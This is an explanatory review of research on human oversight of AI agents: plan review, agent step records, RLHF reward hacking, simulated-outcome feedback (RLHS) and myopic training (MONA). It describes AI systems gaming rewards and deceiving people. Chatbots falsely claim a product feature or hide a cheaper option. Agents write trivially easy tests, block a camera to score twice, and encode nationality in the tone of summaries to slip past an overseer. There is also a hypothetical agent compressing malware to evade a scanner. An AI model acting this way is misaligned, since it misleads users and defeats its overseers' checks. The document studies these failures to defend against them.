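Editing improved only the currency plan, which put two transactions into one step. The assistant could carry out only one action per step, so it always missed a transaction. A tutorial had explained this rule, and participants could fix the plan by splitting the step, but few got the correct result.

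Editing made all three good plans worse on average. In the alarm task, it also significantly reduced the share of correct results. Across all the tasks, editors used the delete button 394 times, more than the buttons for adding and splitting steps combined. Some of them presumably deleted details that looked redundant but that the assistant needed later. People may also feel they ought to change something when a screen prompts them to edit.

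Editing may have done slightly more damage than the table shows. The researchers excluded four people who had produced more than three low-quality plans, which removed some of the worst editing from the results. Only one of the original plans scored that low, so only people who could edit were at risk of exclusion.

Taking part in the execution helped most with the trip to Japan. The plan was good, but the assistant often chose an itinerary that did not match the request. People who checked each instruction could catch the mismatch, and correct results rose from 6 to 23 per cent, though most people still missed it. Averaged over the six tasks, neither kind of involvement significantly changed how often the results were correct.

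### Trust in plans that could not work

In *Plan-Then-Execute*, participants said before each plan was carried out whether they trusted it to produce a correct outcome. Among those who could not edit the plans, an average of 87 per cent trusted the three flawed ones, the same average as for the three good ones.

Some of this trust was reasonable, because the credit card plan usually led to a correct result despite its flaw. But the currency plan never worked as written, and between 80 and 89 per cent trusted it. One participant said, "I mostly left the default plans (they looked fine)", and added that a couple had clearly needed another look.

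Editing the plans did not make people's trust more accurate in any of the six tasks, and it made their trust less accurate in the alarm task. It also made people less confident about the plans and increased mental demand, time pressure and frustration. Joining the execution made them less confident about the execution and required more effort. Lower confidence would be useful if it led people to question the flawed plans in particular, but there is no sign that it did.

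*Plan-Then-Execute* suggests showing the predicted instruction beside each step while the reviewer can still edit the plan. In the currency task, she would have seen a step describing two transactions next to an instruction for only one, and could have noticed the problem without remembering the rule from the tutorial. This would work only when the agent can predict its instructions, which is difficult if a later step depends on what an earlier one finds.

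### Clearer records of an agent's steps

Many agents also show a record of what they have done, including searches, reasons and screenshots. Reviewers usually read this record after execution, but as when reviewing a plan, they have to find an error in a long and plausible list of steps.

Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, studied such records in three experiments with 12 people each. They used Magentic-UI, the research system that shows an editable plan before it acts. In the first experiment, employees of a large technology company gave the agent three tasks and supervised it using the ordinary record. The result was wrong in 16 of the 31 completed attempts.

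One task was to compare annual passes with daily tickets for a family visiting an aquarium. In six attempts, the agent could not find the price of a youth ticket and estimated it. Only three of the six people noticed, and none of those three then reached the correct answer.

For the second experiment, the researchers made three shorter displays by hand. A flowchart showed the main actions in order. A written summary linked its claims to pictures of the screen. A specification listed the requirements that the answer had to meet, with ticks beside those the agent had satisfied, and the assumptions it had made. Participants saw finished answers and decided whether they were correct:

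| Display | Wrong answers judged correctly | Right answers judged correctly | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 391 s |
| Summary with links | 52% | 83% | 390 s |
| Specification | 65% | 100% | 525 s |

People did best with the specification but also took longest with it. Each display had its own three questions, so the specification's questions may have been easier to judge. With only three answers per display, two wrong and one right, the percentages are only a rough guide.

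Participants who accepted wrong answers often said that the agent had approached the task sensibly. One wrote that the steps "seem logical, so I would believe it is correct". The flowchart may have encouraged this reasoning, because it made the general approach easy to follow without showing whether the agent had carried out each step properly. A plan reviewed before execution likewise doesn't show whether the agent will carry out each step properly.

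A specification can also repeat the agent's mistakes. When the agent wrongly recorded a requirement as met, the researchers still ticked it. This is realistic, since an automatic summary would often rely on the same record, but a reviewer might take the tick as an independent check.

In Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' third experiment, a new interface combined the requirements and assumptions with easier access to the details. Participants found errors considerably faster with it (Hedges' g = −0.65), but their accuracy hardly changed (g = 0.18). Hedges' g is the difference between two averages, measured in standard deviations.

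When people missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right if they were using the new interface (g = 0.85). If confidence followed a bell curve, the average person who missed an error with the new interface would be more confident than about 80 per cent of those who missed one without it. This comparison covers only the missed errors of 12 people, so the true effect could be much smaller. A tidy display could plausibly have this effect, though, because someone who checks a list of requirements and finds them all ticked has a reason to feel sure, even if one of the ticks is wrong.

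The interface listed the agent's assumptions, whereas the people in the study by Ghosh and colleagues had to identify the assumptions themselves. The two studies differ in too many ways to show which approach works better. Reading a list takes less effort, but a reviewer can read it without asking whether each assumption is true.

### Looking up the answer

A cautious reviewer might check the agent's claims online. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Confirmation Bias* with 106 freelance workers in the United Kingdom, although the participants judged answers to questions, not plans. Over several weeks, they answered 48 two-option questions about contract law, evidence law, surgery and translation into Lojban, an invented language. For each question, they read a long answer from GPT-4 and then researched the question online. Half of the participants also received research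 questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer.

After their research, both groups were more confident in GPT-4's answers, even the wrong ones, where confidence should have fallen. The research questions gave no overall advantage. Recchia and colleagues suggest that the rise in confidence came from confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence that supports what one already believes. The participants knew that the system was usually correct, so they had some reason to believe it from the start.

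The results may not apply to plans. A fact about contract law is probably online, but the office manager couldn't look up which of her spreadsheets depend on the old files. She might realise this and inspect the drive instead. But looking up a general claim about a plan can mislead a reviewer because the claim is true. If Grigorev had looked up whether `terraform destroy` is a clean way to remove things that Terraform created, he would have found that it is. He would have become more confident without learning anything about the state file in his folder.

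In an earlier experiment by the same team, 192 people could question GPT-3.5 before answering similar questions. Half of them also read the model's arguments for both possible answers. The model alone was right 75 per cent of the time. People who did not read the arguments were right 69 per cent of the time, and those who did were right 73 per cent of the time, which was not significantly different from the model alone. The chance to question the AI therefore did not help people correct it. Recchia and colleagues limit their conclusions to these simple kinds of help and do not extend them to more elaborate methods.

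Recchia and colleagues also re-examined a 2022 study in which people working with an AI did better than either people or the AI alone. On general-knowledge exam questions, people who answered correctly sent the AI fewer messages on average than those who answered incorrectly (4.5 compared with 5.6). The researchers suggest that many people answered the questions they knew and accepted the AI's answer to the rest, although harder questions may simply have led to longer conversations.

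This strategy can produce good scores without any scrutiny of the AI. Suppose people know the answers to 40 of 100 two-option questions, and an AI is right 75 per cent of the time, both on the questions they know and on those they don't. If they guess the other 60, they will get about 70 right in total. If they accept the AI's answers to those 60 instead, they will get 40 + 45 = 85 right, which beats both the AI and people working alone. But they will also accept all 15 of the AI's errors on those 60 questions.

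## Using human approval to train AI systems

If developers use a reviewer's decisions to train the system that writes the plans, one wrong approval can influence every plan the system writes afterwards.

In reinforcement learning, a system tries actions, receives a numerical reward for each, and gradually learns to take highly rewarded actions more often. The reward can come from a person's judgement. For example, a plan might get 1 point if a reviewer approves it and 0 if she rejects it. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common way to train chatbots, people usually choose the better of two outputs. Developers then train a second model, the reward model, to predict these choices so that it can score far more outputs than people could read.

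Approvers' mistakes in predicting a plan's effects matter more when their approval is used for training, because training favours whatever looks good in advance. Suppose half of an agent's archiving plans warn that some spreadsheets will break, and the other half leave the warning out. The office manager approves 70 per cent of the plans with the warning and 80 per cent of those without it. Leaving the warning out gets more approvals, so with enough training the agent will always leave it out. The manager's approval rate rises only from 75 to 80 per cent, but the share of plans that hide the problem doubles from half to all, even though she is as careful as before.

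This is reward hacking, in which a system earns a high reward by doing something its designers would not want if they understood it. Less harmful biases would have a similar effect. For example, a system trained on the preferences of Planorama's users would probably learn to write shorter, tidier plans that were hardly more helpful.

### Feedback after a simulated outcome

*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) suggests letting evaluators see the consequences before they give feedback. Real consequences can be slow to appear or harmful, so a model simulates them.

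Their argument compares two ways of valuing a conversation in which a chatbot advises a customer. Let U(s) be how well things turn out for her if the world is in state s, for instance if a television really has the feature she needs. Feedback given at once reflects the foresight value,

E_b[U(s)],

which is the average of U over what she believes about the world after the conversation (b). Feedback given after a simulation reflects the hindsight value,

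E_w[U(s)],

which is the average over what a separate world model predicts (w). The chatbot's words can change her beliefs. They cannot change the world model's predictions if developers keep the conversation out of its input, so the chatbot can raise the hindsight value only by helping her choose better.

Suppose a television has a 20 per cent chance of having a feature that a customer wants. Buying it is worth 1 to her if it has the feature and −1 if it doesn't, and buying nothing is worth 0. If a chatbot makes her 90 per cent sure that it has the feature, she buys it. The foresight value of the purchase, based on her belief, is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, but the hindsight value, based on the actual chance, is 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6. An honest chatbot would lead her to buy nothing, which is worth 0 on both measures. Exaggeration therefore scores higher than honesty under immediate feedback, but lower under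 feedback given after a simulation.

A simulation also has to stop somewhere. Liang and colleagues show that stopping after N steps changes the estimated difference between two systems by at most

γ^(N+1) × R / (1 − γ),

where R is the range of possible rewards in one step, and γ is how much each step counts relative to the one before. With γ at 0.9 and R at 1, the total at stake is 10 points. The error can be as large as 9 points with no simulation, 1.1 after 20 steps and 0.05 after 50. Slow harms therefore need long simulations. An evaluator who saw only the first five years of the fishery plan would still see 878 tonnes of fish.

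### The chatbot experiments

Liang and colleagues tested the method on chatbots that gave advice about shopping, restaurants and online courses. In each conversation, the chatbot could see the prices and eight features of three options, while the customer had to ask about the features. A larger language model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the customer, simulated the outcomes and gave the feedback.

The researchers scored each choice by its true utility. A purchase without the required feature scores −1, and buying nothing scores 0. The score for a suitable purchase is the lowest price among suitable options divided by the price paid. In one example, the customer needed a television with 8K resolution. Two televisions had it, priced at $1,438 and $1,860. A third cost $1,010, but its resolution was unspecified. A chatbot trained on immediate feedback claimed that the cheapest one had 8K resolution,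 and the customer bought it. A chatbot trained with simulated outcomes recommended the $1,438 television, which scores 1. The $1,860 television would have scored 0.77.

The table shows the shopping results for Llama-2-7B, a small model from 2023, under two training methods. In PPO, the chatbot produces new answers during training, and a reward model scores them. In DPO, it learns directly from a fixed set of comparisons. Satisfaction ranges from −1 to 1.

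| Training method | Feedback | Satisfaction | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Immediate | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| PPO | After simulated outcome | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| DPO | Immediate | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| DPO | After simulated outcome | 0.35 | 0.18 |

Since no choice scores below −1, an average of −0.71 means at least 71 per cent of the simulated customers bought something that lacked the feature they needed. They were almost as satisfied as the scale allowed. Simulated outcomes removed most of this damage, but an average of 0.18 is only slightly better than buying nothing. Immediate feedback did significantly more harm with PPO than with DPO, perhaps because a chatbot that keeps trying new answers finds more of the evaluator's mistakes.

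Liang and colleagues then had 200 people in the United States use one of two shopping chatbots built on Llama-3-8B. Participants made a choice and rated the service. Those who had bought something then learned whether it met their requirement, and everyone rated the service again. Buyers could also return the item, and the researchers counted a return as regret.

| Measure | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained with simulated outcomes |
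|---|---|---|
| First rating (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Second rating (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The first ratings were nearly the same, so a developer who collected only those would have seen no reason to prefer either chatbot. Among people who used the chatbot trained on immediate feedback, the first rating did not correlate significantly with how well the purchase turned out (p = 0.47).

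The study covered only ten shopping scenarios, and the researchers had generated the chatbots' answers in advance, so the 200 participants judged far fewer than 200 different conversations. Still, the chatbot trained with simulated outcomes did better fairly consistently across the scenarios. The researchers also excluded people who finished in under 90 seconds or explained their ratings inadequately. They do not report how many people they excluded, but it would take many exclusions to produce a gap this large.

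These people tested the finished chatbots but did not train them. To check whether the AI evaluator was a fair substitute for people, Liang and colleagues compared its preferences with those of 30 people in each of ten other scenarios. It matched the majority in all ten. That is encouraging, but an evaluator that matched the majority only three-quarters of the time would get all ten right about once in 18 attempts.

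### When the simulation is wrong

The world model will sometimes be wrong. Liang and colleagues argue that its errors do less harm than a person's mistaken predictions, because the chatbot cannot influence the world model's errors. When they simulated outcomes with the chatbot's own, weaker model, true utility under PPO fell only from 0.18 to 0.12, still far above the −0.71 with immediate feedback.

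But the simulator's task was easy, since it only had to determine whether a purchase met a stated requirement. When simulating a fishery, it could make the same error every time, and a system can learn to write plans that benefit from such errors even if it cannot change them. For example, a simulator that wrongly projected steady growth would show a stable stock even if the council delayed the 100-tonne limit for ten years, by which time the real stock could no longer sustain a 100-tonne catch. Training on many such simulations would reward the agent for proposing delay.

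Keeping an agent's words away from the simulator is also harder when the agent writes plans. In the shop, the simulator's only necessary input is what the customer bought. Simulating a plan requires the plan's contents as input, and a misleading description could distort the simulation as well as mislead the reviewer. Developers could give the simulator the exact commands without the agent's explanation, but only once the agent has written those commands.

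An accurate simulation can still mislead if it leaves something out. In another of the shop's examples, a customer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two had them, at $770 and $950. A chatbot trained with simulated outcomes mentioned only the $950 one, and the customer bought it. The outcome would have shown that it had the right racks, but not that a cheaper one did too. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that this kind of hindsight may still encourage a chatbot to conceal prices. Similarly, a simulation of a plan could show the drive half empty but leave out the broken spreadsheets.

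Simulations may also add little when the judge already knows enough. *Augur* (2026) describes a system that simulates how people would react to product and policy changes. Four AI models judged the same 50 decisions with and without its simulations. The simulations did not meet a preset standard for helping overall, though they helped most when the decision's title gave a model little information. People might use the simulations differently than the AI models did.

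### Rewarding a step without waiting for its outcome

In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) address what they call multi-step reward hacking. An agent that acts over many steps may take one step that looks harmless and another that exploits it, producing an outcome that looks good but isn't. Showing a judge that outcome would only make approval more likely.

Ordinary reinforcement learning credits an action with its own reward and all the rewards that follow, often counting later ones for less. Myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval (MONA) credits it only with

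r^I + r^A,

where r^I is the immediate reward for the action, and r^A is an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. The overseer can be a person or a model that stands in for one. Filan (2025), introducing an interview with David Lindner, one of the method's developers, describes the standard as a person's sense of whether the actions are generally good.

Suppose an early action makes a large reward possible three steps later. Ordinary reinforcement learning makes the agent more likely to repeat the early action, even if nobody understood why it helped. In MONA, the later reward affects only how likely the agent is to repeat the later action. The agent becomes more likely to repeat the early action only if that action earned an immediate reward or the overseer expected it to be useful. Farquhar and colleagues use a causal diagram to prove that an agent under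 MONA has an incentive to influence the current state, reward and approval, but not later states or rewards. The agent therefore still has an incentive to make its current action look better to the overseer than it is.

### Tests that are too easy

In one experiment, the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash solved programming problems in two steps. It first wrote ten tests, each with an input and the expected output, and then wrote a program. Another model graded the tests for validity and correctness, but not for whether they covered the whole problem. The program's reward depended on how many of the tests it passed, with a penalty for length.

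The agent could cheat by writing correct tests that were too easy. Suppose thorough tests and easy tests both get full marks, which are worth 0.1 points. The program then passes eight of the ten thorough tests, for 0.8 points, or all ten easy ones, for 1 point. Leaving out the length penalty, the two methods would credit the test-writing step as follows:

| Tests | Ordinary reinforcement learning | MONA |
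|---|---|---|
| Thorough | 0.1 + 0.8 = 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Easy | 0.1 + 1.0 = 1.1 | 0.1 |

Ordinary reinforcement learning favours the easy tests, while MONA gives the agent no reason to prefer them.

In the experiment, ordinary reinforcement learning produced this kind of cheating. For a problem that asked for a sorted list, the agent wrote the same test ten times, with the numbers 1 to 5 already in order. Its program returned the list unchanged and passed every test. The agent trained with MONA wrote a program that sorted the list. Over ten training runs with each method, ordinary reinforcement learning earned more training reward, but MONA produced programs that did better on separate, high-quality tests.

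Both methods used the same grader, which could not detect the cheating, so the improvement did not come from better oversight. The setting was somewhat artificial, because the researchers told the model to act as a bad programmer so that training would have something to improve. MONA also cannot stop cheating within a single step, so the agent could still have written a program that recognised each test and returned the expected answer.

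### The limits of the overseer's foresight

An agent trained with MONA has little reason to learn strategies that the overseer cannot follow, even good ones, because they earn no extra approval. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a move that the Go program AlphaGo played against the champion Lee Sedol. The move looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. An overseer judging it in advance would probably not have approved it.

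The agent can still do better than the overseer. Suppose an expert's approval of each action correctly measures how well she would do if she took over afterwards. Farquhar and colleagues prove that an agent that always takes the action with the highest sum of immediate reward and approval will do at least as well as the expert. The agent can compare every available action, including some that she would not have thought of.

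The proof holds only if the expert estimates those prospects correctly. If a council wrongly believed that a smaller catch would restore the fish population, it would rate highly plans that only slow the decline, and the agent would learn to write such plans. Later fish counts would not correct this, because MONA deliberately leaves outcomes out of the reward.

Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, tried replacing ideal approval with a learned estimate. Camera Dropbox is a small grid game from the original research in which an agent should push one box into a hole. A camera then ends the game, but an agent that blocks the camera can push in a second box and score twice. In the original data, which Heath rechecked, agents trained with ordinary reinforcement learning cheated in 91.5 per cent of games. Agents trained with MONA and ideal approval never cheated, and did what the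 designers intended in 99.9 per cent of games.

Heath then trained two simple models to predict whether an action would lead to the intended behaviour or to cheating, and used the difference between their predictions as the approval. In the best run, the agent never cheated but did what the designers intended in only 11.9 per cent of games. This is weak evidence that learned approval is safe, because an agent that usually fails to do anything useful may not have learned enough to cheat. The experiments used at most 3,072 training steps, compared with about a million in the original, and Heath ran most configurations only once. Longer training could produce a more capable agent, more cheating or both.

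### Choosing between them

Feedback after a simulation helps a judge who would recognise a bad outcome but cannot foresee it. MONA instead requires a judge who can foresee whether a step will help, and it protects against outcomes that look better than they are. Farquhar and colleagues classify the problem in the shop as single-step reward hacking. MONA would not have solved that problem, because the false claim about the television earned its reward immediately.

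They also warn that basing approval on outcomes can bring multi-step cheating back. They tested this with loan applications. An agent summarised each application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then decided from the summary alone. The researchers constructed the data so that nationality always indicated the "correct" decision, while the applicant's finances did so only 70 per cent of the time. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent learned to convey nationality through the tone of its summaries, but with MONA it did not. When the researchers based approval on how well an unchanging copy of the model decided from each summary, the agent again learned to convey nationality, even under short-sighted training.

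That result is evidence against using outcomes to train an agent that can influence how a later step turns them into a reward. It does not show that simulated outcomes would have caused cheating in the shop, where the customer made a single choice and the simulator checked it against a stated requirement. Neither team compared the two methods on the same task.

Simulated outcomes seem the better choice when effects appear quickly, the simulation includes everything the judge cares about, and the agent cannot tamper with the simulation. A trial run on a copy of the shared drive would meet these conditions fairly well, because the office manager would only need to recognise the damage rather than predict it.

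MONA is more suitable when an agent takes many steps, could interfere with the measurement of its success, and has an overseer who understands the individual steps. Farquhar and colleagues imagine an agent that makes money by sending malicious software, and a scanner that detects the code. If developers used ordinary reinforcement learning to penalise detection, the agent might learn to compress the code so that the scanner missed it. With MONA, compressing the code would earn no extra reward unless the overseer thought it was useful. In 2025, they thought MONA was probably unnecessary for the systems of the time and recommended better monitoring first, except where even rare hidden failures would be unacceptable.

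Neither method suits the fishery well. A simulation depends on the disputed assumption about how fast the fish multiply, and a council that reasons badly about accumulation is a poor overseer. Developers could ask a biologist to approve the plans, or train overseers on simulations of other fisheries before they judge the agent's plans. Such training would use outcomes to improve the overseers' foresight, but the agent's reward would still not depend on the outcomes of its own actions. This approach is untested, and the overseers would learn any error that the simulations shared.
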